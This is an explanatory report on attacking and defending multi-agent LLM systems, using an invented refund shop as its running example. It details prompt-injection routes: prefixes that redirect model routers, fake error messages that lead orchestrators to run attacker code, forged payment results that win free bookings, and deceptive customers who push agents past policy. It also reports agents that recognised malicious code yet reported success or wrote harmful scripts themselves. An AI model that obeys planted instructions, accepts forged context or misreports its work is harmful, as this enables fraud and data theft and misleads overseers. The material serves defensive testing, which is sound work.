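Zhang and colleagues also built a defence, RerouteGuard, a small classifier that checks each request before it reaches the router. It compares the request with each of four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the pairs are classified as different in kind. They trained it on simple questions, with and without attack prefixes, and tested it on prefixes that weren't in the training data. The check takes about 0.009 seconds per request.

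Detection accuracy was between 99% and 100% on all four test sets, and the attacks' success rate at moving simple questions to the strong model fell from at least 86% to zero. The alternatives did much worse. A perplexity filter missed every prefix written in ordinary language, and Meta's PromptGuard flagged nearly all normal questions too. Letting the four routers vote barely helped, because the same prefixes worked on all of them.

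The false alarms deserve more attention than the detection rate. Zhang and colleagues put the average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. On 11,421 genuinely hard questions, accuracy was 96%, so about one in 25 would have been blocked. At that rate, the shop would turn away about eight customers from its 200 hard messages a day. It could send flagged messages to the small model instead of blocking them. That would keep its bill down, but it would also make the small model easy to reach for anyone trying to get their messages sent there.

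The detector's success may also depend on how familiar the attack is. The test prefixes were new, but they were produced by the same three methods as the training prefixes. When the researchers let an attacker use the detector's output score to refine a prefix, the attack's success rate stayed at zero. With full access to the detector's internals, the rate rose to between 26% and 32%. The researchers didn't adapt the ordinary-language attack in this way, and nobody outside the team took part in the tests. An owner who adopts such a detector should therefore keep its internals private and retest it with attacks its makers haven't tried.

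### How providers route flagged requests

The experiments above involve routers that weigh difficulty against cost. Some live products also switch models when a request looks sensitive or dangerous, and the switch can go in either direction.

OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to models it considered better suited to them. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that these conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI (2025) planned to use GPT-5 Instant for these conversations, for faster responses.

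Anthropic sends some flagged requests to a less capable model. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Higher-risk cybersecurity requests may go to the older Opus 4.8, and some biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. No model answers attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The fallback model has its own safety systems and can also refuse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the attacker gained because the cheaper model had worse safeguards.

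The user now sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, however, the system card said that Claude would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models and would not notify the user, as Willison reported. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. With a hidden change like the original one, a tester would unknowingly record results from a model that wasn't behaving as it normally would.

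Anthropic's checks also cover files, search results and memory, so content the user didn't type can cause a switch. In the consumer apps, the conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. An attacker might therefore downgrade another person's conversation by planting a suitable document where the assistant will read it. This seems a more realistic route to the second harm than intercepting messages, though none of the published tests here included it.

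The security firm Adversa AI has made a stronger claim, that adding a short phrase to harmful requests sent them to a less secure model behind GPT-5's router. Zhang and colleagues repeat this claim but didn't test that router themselves, so it rests on the company's own account.

### What a tester measures

The first thing to measure is which model answered, since it may not be the one the shop's code requested. For Anthropic's API, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) recommends checking the usage record, which lists each model that worked on the reply. A marker in the reply shows most switches, but it is absent if an earlier message had already moved the conversation to the other model.

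The same guide points to gaps that a tester can look for in the code. Developers have to set the fallback on every request, and a retry button that builds its own request can omit it. Each agent also switches models separately, so the shop's refund agent could be on Opus 4.8 while its orchestrator stays on Fable 5. Without a fallback, a flagged request returns a refusal with HTTP status 200, the usual success code, and software that checks only for error codes might treat it as a normal reply.

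Testers can trigger these switches too. Anthropic lists penetration testing among the requests that may fall back to another model, so a tester who sends an attack message to Opus 5 might end up testing Opus 4.8.

To measure cost, the tester next sends the same ordinary messages unaltered, with random text and with the attack prefix. For each version, the tester compares the share that reaches the large model with ε and adds up the bill. Refusals can also cost money. In June, Bricken and colleagues described requests blocked before any output as free of input charges, but according to Anthropic's later page for Opus 5 and 5.5, the company charges for them in three categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

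Last, the tester measures how well each model's safeguards hold by bypassing the router, sending the same hostile messages to each model directly and recording how often each one complies. The weighted average of these rates then shows how a given change in routing would affect overall compliance. If an attacker can control the route, it is sensible to plan for the weaker model's rate. For example, if the small model calls the refund tool improperly in 30% of attempts and the large one in 5%, the shop should plan for 30%, unless the tool's code blocks the payment whichever model calls it.

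If the shop retrains its router on live traffic, these tests should run on a copy, because a tester's own messages could accidentally bias the next version. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker who can submit many requests and see where they go may be able to bias it too.

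## Can an attacker choose which agent or tool acts?

An orchestrator's choice usually matters more than a model router's, because the agents it chooses between have different tools. Only one agent in the invented shop can send money, so an outsider who can bring that agent into a conversation about something else is closer to triggering a payment. In published tests, outside text often changed which agent did the work, sometimes without any agent breaking its instructions.

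### What the orchestrator reads

When an orchestrator picks an agent, the orchestrator's context contains the user's request, the names and descriptions of the available agents, and anything earlier agents have returned. The chosen agent's report or an error message is then added to the context, and the orchestrator picks again.

Outside text can reach the requests, agent reports and error messages that an orchestrator reads. The customer writes the request, and the order agent's report summarises an order record that may contain a gift message typed by whoever placed the order. Software normally produces error messages, but a document can open with an imitation that a model can't easily distinguish from a real one. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content that agents produce from the status reports and errors that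 guide the system's next step, but an orchestrator receives both as text in one context.

Agent descriptions are safe as long as the shop's own developers write them all. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that once outside agents can join, a compromised one can pass for a trusted agent by forging the name and role it reports.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much such labels matter. They gave each of eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol, four agents, one with a harmful goal. The orchestrator could see a label for each agent, such as whether its model came from the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator obtained the harmful agent's answer in 26% of tasks when these family labels were true and in 75% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what the system did rose much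 less, from 18% to 25%. The examples in the paper change the set of models along with the label, so some of the difference may come from the models.

Similarly, getting a model to choose a malicious tool doesn't always lead to harm. *A2M* (2026) tested malicious tools offered through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models. GPT-5 called the attacker's tool in 65% to 76% of cases, depending on the scenario. But the attack achieved only one of its three harmful goals, and did so 22% of the time.

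### Three failures that look alike

The logs can separate three causes of an undeserved refund, each of which needs a different fix.

| Failure | Example in the refund assistant | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys a planted instruction | A customer's account of a fault includes an order to record the item as eligible, and the refund agent does so | The right agent had the work, but hostile text changed its answer |
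| An instruction spreads between agents | The order agent copies a command from a gift message into its report, the orchestrator repeats it, and the refund agent acts on it | The same command turns up in several agents' contexts |
| The wrong component gets the work | A customer asks where a parcel is. The gift message imitates a lookup error that only the refund agent can clear, so the orchestrator calls the refund agent | Each agent reported accurately, but one of them had no business being there |

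One attack can combine all three. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives separate success rates for a system of six agents: 16% for hijacking the orchestrator's task, 31% for injection from one agent to another and 28% for injections that cascade through the system. Successful cascades did the most damage because a single compromised agent caused the whole system to fail.

Models may also be less likely to refuse a request from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command that another agent passed on without any persuasive framing.

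### A false error that ends in running code

Triedman and colleagues studied how an attacker can misdirect work in three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the simplest version of their attack, a user asks the system to show a file. The attacker has put a fake access error in the file, claiming that it must be run as a program before anyone can read it. The file agent reports this error to the orchestrator. To finish the user's task, the orchestrator passes the file to an agent that can execute code. That agent runs the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

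The file agent accurately repeats the file's contents, but through what the researchers call "laundering", the attacker's demand now reaches the orchestrator as a status report from a trusted part of the system.

In the main experiment, a web page led the system to download the malicious file. The table shows how often the system ran the attacker's code. Each figure covers 60 runs, ten for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three styles of fake error.

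| Framework and way of choosing the next agent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger (Magentic-One) | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger (Selector) | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order (Round Robin) | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
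| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

GPT-4o systems therefore ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts, and the only 100% result was for GPT-4o-mini. The paper also gives averages across models of 45% to 64%, but these don't match its own table. Simple averages of the figures above run from about 49% to 77%, so it is safer to rely on the individual results.

In control tests, the systems opened harmless files and pages in 86% to 100% of attempts, so they were working. When users asked for the malicious action outright, GPT-4o never carried it out and GPT-4o-mini did so 6% of the time, so the disguise explains nearly all of the attack's success against those two models. The Gemini models complied with 37% to 41% of the direct requests, so part of their result reflects a general tendency to run dangerous code.

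The attack that Triedman and colleagues describe is a form of indirect prompt injection, new in that it imitates the messages a system uses to coordinate itself. They conclude that it belongs to a new class because three known injection templates almost never worked. That is weak evidence for ruling out ordinary injection, since a better-written template might have worked.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the file arrived. When the file was already on the user's computer, the rate with GPT-4o fell from 90% to 8% on MetaGPT but rose from 58% to 97% on Magentic-One. Testing only one route would therefore have given a misleading ranking of the two systems.

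Attacks were not always stopped when an agent noticed the danger. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything harmful, so the file agent wrote a malicious script itself and labelled it as dangerous. Another agent then executed it.

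### Newer models

Those four models are now old. Experiments on newer models used related attacks rather than the same code-execution test, and the results are mixed.

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, used web pages to trap two agents in a loop. One page contains instructions for a shopping agent to state its role and involve a research agent. The research agent then opens another page, whose instructions use that role to send the task back to the shopping agent. The shopping agent delegates again before its earlier delegation has finished, and the run crashes.

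The attack succeeded in 80% of trials on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected the trick 92% of the time. The harm here is an outage. The researchers counted a success when CrewAI reported a particular error, so the same loop might waste money on another framework without crashing it. In the shop, a similar trick could keep a conversation passing back and forth between the order agent and the refund agent, increasing the bill.

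In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding products, with current models. They hid a forged record among genuine files and asked a question that the forgery answered wrongly. In one version, the forgery was a note from a supposed senior archivist. When the orchestrators, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, read the files themselves, they made one error in 360 runs between them. When they had to delegate the reading to a cheaper model, Claude Code gave the forged answer in 20 of 180 runs and Codex in 44 of 180. With a delegate as strong as the orchestrator, there were almost no errors.

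Judging by Claude Code's logs, this probably happened because the orchestrator often had to decide without knowing that source information was missing, a detail that would have given the forgery away. In a test with several forged documents, the orchestrator noticed the missing information in all 180 runs when it opened the files itself, but the cheaper agent's report mentioned it in only 96.

A strong orchestrator can still be unsafe on its own. Codex accepted another forgery, styled as an official correction, in 172 of 180 runs without delegating anything. But the products resisted explicit planted instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tested them, which suggests that a test suite made only of commands would miss the weakness. In the refund assistant, a tester should also plant a plausible false record, such as an order note saying the shop has already accepted a return. The test should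 use the cheap model if the order agent runs on it, since a good result with the larger model may not carry over.

### A recruited agent in ServiceNow

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni publicly described an attack on a live product, ServiceNow's AI agent platform Now Assist. Agents on the platform can find each other and share work without a workflow connecting them. By default, agents published to the same channel join the same team and are discoverable, often without their owner realising it.

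Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, created a ServiceNow user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he wrote a ticket containing an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into his own, with the help of other agents if necessary. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could read and summarise tickets but couldn't change them, so the platform brought in a record management agent that could. The second agent copied the confidential text into Costello's ticket, where the user he had created could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

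In the ServiceNow attack, the low-privileged party was the user who wrote the ticket, and the agent that recruited another was one of ServiceNow's own. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, because Now Assist agents normally take on the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* wrongly describes malicious low-privileged agents recruiting more privileged ones. The recruited agent, which handled record management, had a tool that the first agent lacked. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

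ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello largely agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was expected under certain default settings and not a bug in the AI. A fully patched system can therefore still be exposed, so the assessment has to include which agents share a team, which can discover each other and which tools run without a person's approval. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, but its main recommendations are settings that customers can change themselves.

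### Warnings, filters and hidden labels

The simplest defences change the models' input. Malla and Siby added safety instructions to every agent, which cut the loop attack's success rate from 100% to 8% on one model but only modestly on the others.

*ACIArena* (2026) tested defences against instructions that spread between agents, using AutoGen on coding tasks. Without a defence, hijacking succeeded 93% of the time and the system scored 58% on normal tasks. Repeating the user's request after outside text lowered hijacking to 80% without hurting normal performance, but data theft rose from 54% to 60%. A guardrail called AGrail lowered hijacking to 36% but also reduced the score on normal tasks to 32%, so an owner who looked only at the attack figures would miss that the system failed at most of its ordinary work.

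Mao and colleagues tried three defences on one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three different agent programs. Hiding the agents' labels improved 20 of 24 measures, but the end-of-task harm score still rose slightly in two of the three programs. Proving that labels were genuine made that score worse in all three. A genuine label shows which model an agent runs on, but that model may still have read something hostile. In one program, requiring a check before any change raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds and barely affected the harm score.

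These measures can lower the odds of all three failures, but they don't rule out any of them.

### Permissions tied to the original user

A stronger rule is that no agent may do anything the person asking couldn't do. The shop's order lookup would take the customer's identity from her signed-in session, never from text an agent supplies. Even if she misled the orchestrator, she would see only her own orders.

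This leaves a gap when a user with more access than the attacker triggers a planted instruction. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a system with a database agent, an email agent and an orchestrator. Code prevented ordinary users from reading a table of social security numbers, so instead of asking for it, the attacker put an instruction in a public table. When a privileged user later asked a harmless question that involved the public table, the database agent fetched the numbers and the orchestrator had the email agent send them out.

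The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every four to nine queries, depending on the database and how much the attacker knew about it. GPT-4.1 leaked it once in every 17 to 56 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was only the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the system leaked the data about once in every six to 16 queries. The weaker database agent had paraphrased the instruction in a way that hid its purpose. These models all date from 2025, but Wang and Mannby found a similar loss of warning signs with newer ones.

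The shop would face the same problem if a support manager asked the assistant to summarise the day's tickets. The assistant could then follow instructions planted in one ticket, using the manager's rights. It helps to limit the assistant's rights to the task as well as the person, so that when asked for a summary it can read tickets but can't change or send anything. But permissions don't stop a customer who is entitled to request a refund on her own order from misleading the refund agent about the fault. Naik and colleagues built access control into every version of their system, so their results don't show how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

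### A fixed list of permitted handovers

Ordinary code can also reject any handover that isn't on a list of allowed handovers. The orchestrator may propose calling the refund agent during a parcel enquiry, but the code will reject the call. AppOmni's advice to split agents into small teams, each with only the agents its task needs, is a less precise way to restrict handovers. The code can also stop delegation loops by preventing an agent from returning a task to the agent that sent it, or by limiting the number of handovers.

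Running agents in a fixed order doesn't by itself stop an attack. In AutoGen's round-robin setting, agents took turns in a preset order with no orchestrator choosing between them, yet GPT-4o still ran the attacker's code in 73% of attempts. The agent that could execute code always got a turn. A fixed order helps only if it leaves dangerous agents out of tasks that don't need them.

Many of the shop's honest conversations go from the order agent to the refund agent, so the list has to depend on what the customer asked for. The code should record that request before any agent reads an order or a ticket. Planted instructions can still pass along permitted routes, and an agent that belongs in the task can still follow them. A rigid list will also block some honest requests, such as a parcel enquiry that becomes a refund request when the parcel turns out to be lost. The shop can estimate how often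 this would happen by replaying past conversations and counting the handovers the list would have refused.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets the plan before the system reads any untrusted documents. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values such as a date or an address. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

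If a customer asks where her parcel is, the program contains only an order lookup and a reply. A fake error in the gift message might produce a wrong delivery date, but it can't add a call to the refund agent, because the program has no such step. The design prevents most misdirected work and keeps commands in documents from being passed on as commands. It also gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, since a system that can't change course because of what it reads will handle some genuine errors badly. The additional model calls also cost money.

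CaMeL protects a user from other people's text, so it trusts the user's own request. In the shop, the customer may be the attacker, and a program written from her message could include a refund she isn't owed. To prevent this, the developers would have to write the permitted programs themselves and let the model choose among them. Even then, a program that works correctly would pass a false "eligible" value to the refund step.

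## Can a required stage be skipped?

An attacker can skip a required stage if the component that takes the final step doesn't check that the earlier stages were completed. Programmers made this mistake long before language models existed. If the workflow uses a model, attackers can also exploit the mistake by persuading the model to ignore a rule or by giving it false evidence that a stage is complete.

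### Step three without step two

MITRE's *CWE-841*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes products that need a user to do several things in order but don't enforce the order. In one example, a file server is supposed to receive a username, then a password, then a request for a file. If it accepts a password and a request without a username, it may send the file anyway. In another, a server checks that the user has logged in before it sends a file, but not before it lists the files in a directory.

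An application must enforce the order of steps and also prevent users from omitting a step, interrupting it or taking too long over it. One flaw on MITRE's list let an attacker see parts of a restricted page by cancelling a dialog.

OWASP's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* is the standard test for this weakness in web applications. According to Hackinglife's summary of version 4.2, published on a personal site under the same title, the tester reads the project's documentation for ways to skip or reorder steps, then tries to bypass every sequence they found. On a web shop, this could mean requesting the order confirmation without visiting the payment page.

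OWASP requires an application to process the steps in order, without skipping any, and for the same user (*Only business logic flows for the same user in sequential step order*). In the refund assistant, the same-user condition means that one customer's identity check must not count towards another customer's refund.

The weakness has already appeared in agent software. CVELogic's *CWE-841* page lists a flaw, published on 28 May 2026, in AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents.

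### Four places to put a gate

A developer can put the same rule in at least four places. The table uses the shop's rule that a refund above $200 needs a manager's approval.

| Where the gate sits | How it works in the refund assistant | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The prompt tells the refund agent to get approval first | Persuade the agent to make an exception |
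| The model's reading of the conversation | The refund agent looks for an approval in its context before it pays | Put a false approval in the context |
| The orchestrator's code | Software keeps the refund tool out of reach until it has recorded an approval | Find a route to the tool that doesn't pass through this code |
| The final service | The refund service looks up the approval in the shop's records whenever a request arrives | Create a false record, or mislead the person or model that creates a genuine one |

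The first two usually occur together, since an agent told to wait for approval must also decide whether approval has arrived. But they fail for different reasons. An agent that never knowingly breaks a rule can still make a payment because it believes a false statement, and stricter wording in the prompt won't correct that belief.

A gate in the orchestrator's code prevents the model from choosing to skip the stage, but only on routes the orchestrator controls. A second agent with the same tool, or a background job that retries failed refunds, may issue a refund without passing the gate. A check in the refund service covers all these routes because every refund has to go through that service. The shop may still want the orchestrator's gate so that customers don't reach the end of a conversation only to have the refund refused.

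### A forged payment

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) shows how an AI agent's false belief can lead to a real transaction. Amit, who works for the security company Akamai, targets Varda, an AI travel agent invented for the demonstration. Varda can search for flights, take payments, make bookings and send emails. Its instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record, and it checks for the payment by looking in the conversation.

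The attacker first learns the payment rule by asking Varda about its procedures, then probes further to find out what tools it has. The booking tool requires an identifier for the flight offer and a payment number. To learn what a payment result looks like, the attacker makes an ordinary $487.50 booking with a real or test card and asks Varda to show what the payment tool returned.

Next, the attacker searches for a flight costing $602.24 and asks for its offer identifier, which the interface hides but Varda doesn't treat as secret. The attacker then types a fake report from the payment tool, showing a successful $602.24 payment and an invented payment number. A second text imitates Varda's acknowledgement and its decision to continue. When the attacker asks for the ticket, Varda finds the fake report in its context and calls the booking service.

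The booking service receives a genuine offer identifier and a payment number in the right format. It confirms the booking without looking that number up in the payments database, so the attacker gets a free flight.

The attack works only if neither Varda nor the booking service looks up the payment. If Varda had checked with one of its payment tools, it would have found no such transaction and had no reason to book. If the booking service had looked up the number, it would have refused the request even though the forgery had fooled Varda. The service checked only that the payment number field was filled in, so requiring a number did not ensure that anyone had paid.

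Amit recommends that the booking service verify the payment itself and treat every value from an agent as untrusted. The service can run the same check on every request, regardless of the model's output or which agent is calling. Having Varda make the lookup is less reliable, because it might do it in one conversation and omit it in the next, and another forged message might cause it to skip the lookup as already done.

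The booking service has to check more than whether the payment number exists, because the attacker already has a genuine one from the $487.50 booking and could reuse it. The service also needs to confirm that the payment succeeded, belongs to this customer, matches the price and hasn't already been used for another booking. A simpler design would have the service look up the payment from the customer and the offer, so that the model never supplies a payment number.

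Amit notes that the forged exchange could also arrive in a web page that Varda's trip planner reads, much as false errors reached the orchestrators in the experiments on misdirected delegation. The booking service's check would also stop this version, because it doesn't depend on how the text reached the model.

Varda is a constructed case from Akamai, which sells a defence called Firewall for AI. Amit doesn't name the model or report how many attempts the forgery took, so the case doesn't show how often a real agent would accept one. Some models may recognise that a tool result typed by a user is false. Trail of Bits' audit of Comet is better evidence that a real product can accept forged context, since Comet's assistant acted on a permission the user had never given. Varda is useful to a tester because the booking service's mistake is easy to look for and doesn't depend on the model.

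### Two reports about live products

Rein Security, another security company, claims to have found a chain of weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein found them on 12 March 2026, told the retailer the next day and published its report on 16 July. Rein said then that the retailer still hadn't fixed them.

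The company describes five stages:

1. The product comparison feature fetched outside web content, which let the researchers plant instructions for the assistant.
2. The app's search field handled text differently from the main chat and had weaker filtering.
3. The assistant disclosed parts of its internal prompt and information about its tools.
4. The researchers built an input that, they say, ran code in the agent's backend environment.
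5. They found Google Maps keys in the mobile app's decrypted traffic.

The second stage is the most relevant to gates. The retailer's classifier was supposed to keep conversations to shopping, but Rein says text typed into the search field could bypass it. The file server that checked for a login before one command but not another had the same flaw. A tester should therefore try each attack through every input that reaches the model, including search boxes, product reviews and uploaded files.

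Outsiders can't confirm much of this because Rein withheld the retailer's name, citing legal reasons, and SecurityInfoWatch relays Rein's account without independent confirmation. The claim about running code is the most serious and would need the most evidence. The fifth stage seems more like a separate discovery, since anyone inspecting the app's traffic could find the keys without attacking the assistant.

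TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a check that came too late in Manus, an agent that can work with a user's email. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent a message containing a hidden instruction to a Gmail account connected to Manus. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

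They then disguised a harmless piece of code so that the mechanism wouldn't recognise it. When Manus processed the email, it decoded the text and ran the code on a server. It warned the user only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the technique no longer works.

In this case the check reached the right conclusion, but too late. A tester who looked only for the warning would have recorded the defence as successful. Testers have to confirm from the logs that the check finished before the action began. That order isn't guaranteed when safety checks run alongside an agent, as they do by default in OpenAI's toolkit.

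### Agents under pressure from customers

Neither report covers how often an agent gives in to a customer who only argues. Most experiments on this build on tau-bench, a 2024 test by Yao and colleagues, in which a language model plays an airline or retail customer and an agent tries to help while following a written company policy. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the test compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and separately measures whether the agent behaves consistently over repeated trials.

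The original test assumes that customers aren't trying to cheat. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) dropped that assumption and used 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, so a confused agent that did nothing counted as safe.

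Their attacking system, CRAFT, divides the work among four models. One identifies the policy rules that block the customer's request. Another plans a false story, and a third lists true facts that the customer should not mention. The fourth holds the conversation. To cancel an ineligible ticket, for instance, the customer might claim to have bought insurance and leave out that their plans have changed.

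The researchers ran each task four times. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as both the customer and the agent.

| Type of customer | Success per attempt | Success at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreak ("Do Anything Now") | 35% | 50% |
| Ordinary customer with no strategy | 42.5% | 60% |
| Persistent repetition | 47.5% | 65% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70% |
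| Emotional pressure | 50% | 65% |
| CRAFT | 70% | 85% |

The agent broke its policy in 42.5% of conversations with an ordinary customer who used no deception strategy. This result deserves as much attention as CRAFT's 70%. The jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking, so a tester who tried only the jailbreak would have underestimated the risk.

Without the model that planned the false story, CRAFT's success rate fell from 70% to about 47%. Against four other agents, with GPT-4o still playing the customer, the full system succeeded in 54% to 80% of attempts.

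In 30 retail tasks, the policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before sensitive actions, and the agent had a tool for doing so. CRAFT bypassed this requirement in 2.5% of single attempts against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5. The chance of at least one success in four attempts, which Nakash and colleagues emphasise, was 6.7% and 46.7% respectively. The agents may have done better here because the rule was simpler and a tool could verify the customer's identity.

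The team also tried to strengthen the instructions. They told agents that the policy outranked the customer's requests, repeated the whole policy before every reply, or repeated only the relevant parts. Repeating only the relevant parts worked best, but across all the agents, CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks at least once in four attempts.

These models are old, the set of tasks is small, and the attacker had the full policy, which a real customer might not. But the results are still useful for deciding where to put the gate. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) notes that the tools in tau-bench's airline tasks don't enforce the policy and the agent has to check eligibility itself. A cancellation tool that looked up the fare and the insurance would have stopped the false insurance claim, however persuasive the customer was.

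Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 messages seeking unauthorised concessions in ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective technique split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts and got the model to combine them. The models had no tools and Zhang scored only their first reply, so a "success" means only that the model agreed to a concession. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also served as the judges, so each scored some of its own replies.

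### Putting the procedure in code

Agents also skip stages when nobody is attacking them. In *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the customers are cooperative, but a tool may fail or required information may be missing. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs such systems for call centres. They gave one version of each agent the entire procedure in its prompt. In the other version, ordinary code tracked the current stage, gave the model only that stage's instructions and tools, and chose the next stage from the tool's result.

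A conversation scores zero if the agent omits a tool call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of values the agent passed to the tools correctly. An agent that makes three calls in the right order with nine of ten values correct scores 0.9, but it scores zero if it swaps two of the calls.

Across 703 conversations in three kinds of business, GPT-4o scored an average of 0.564 when the procedure was in its prompt and 0.717 when it was in code.

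| Situation | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure in code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools work and the customer has all the information | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| Required information is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When everything went smoothly, the code made no difference. When a step failed or information was missing, the version with everything in its prompt tended to continue, while the version with the code stopped. A tester who runs only complete, successful conversations would miss most of the weakness. For the refund assistant, this means testing what happens when the order lookup times out or the customer never enters the emailed verification code.

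Some errors remained even with the procedure in code. Both versions sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 in place of 720. An agent could invent a payment number in the same way, so the final service's checks protect against accidental errors as well as forgeries. The tests used old models and included no hostile customers.

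*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test of seven mostly newer models. The agents handled 120 customer service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance, and the researchers graded outcome and procedure separately. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. In the other 55.5% of all runs, the agent reached the right outcome without following the procedure, for example by filing a bank dispute without giving the customer a required notice.

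The 55.5% overstates the problem for a security tester. It covers 466 runs, and in 329 of them only a language model acting as judge found a fault, usually in what the agent told the customer or left out. The other 137 runs broke at least one rule that software could check, such as the order of steps or a tool permission. Those 137 are still nearly a quarter of the 582 runs that would have passed a check of the outcome alone.

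Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of submitting the final request. In the usual arrangement, the agent prepares a draft, and software submits it only after the customer has confirmed the same details. In the alternative, the agent submits it directly. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs that passed on both outcome and procedure fell from 20.8% to 0.8% when the agent submitted the request directly.

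The grading included rules that specifically penalised direct submission, so that result makes the evidence for the gate in code look stronger than it is. Without those rules, the figure for direct submission was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The software guaranteed that the customer had confirmed the draft, but it doesn't seem to have made the agent better at duties the software didn't check, such as giving notices.

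### Testing the refund assistant's stages

The tester can turn these failures into five tests. In each test, the tester checks the payment ledger for a result that should be impossible.

| Test | What the tester does | Result that should be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Missing stage | Requests a refund three times on separate orders, leaving out a different check each time | Payment without all the required records |
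| Changed order | Gets approval for a $210 item, then adds a $600 item to the request before the payment goes out | Payment above the approved amount |
| Repetition | Requests the same refund again in a new conversation | A second payment |
| Parallel requests | Requests the same refund from two conversations at the same moment | Two payments |
| Forged evidence | Gives the assistant a false statement that a check is complete | Payment without a genuine record of that check |

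The quickest way to start is to call the refund service directly with an invented approval number, a real one from another order, and one already used for a refund. If the service accepts any of them, it has a fault that improving the model won't fix.

The test for a missing stage should also cover stages that were interrupted or have expired. The tester might start the identity check and abandon it, or complete it and return the next day. The shop must decide how long a check remains valid, and the service should enforce that limit by comparing recorded times.

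A request is at particular risk of being changed after approval when an agent carries its details between stages. The refund service should tie each approval to one order, one customer and one amount. It should also take the amount from the order system, because a figure supplied by the refund agent could change between approval and payment. Human approval works as a gate only if the final service can confirm that the person approved the exact action it is about to perform.

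Repeated requests also need a limit on their combined amount. OWASP's *Testing for business logic* includes a test of whether users can use a function more often than the process allows. For the shop, the tester could split the refund for a $760 order into four requests of $190. To catch this, the service would have to add up the refunds on an order, and perhaps those to a customer within a month, before applying the $200 limit.

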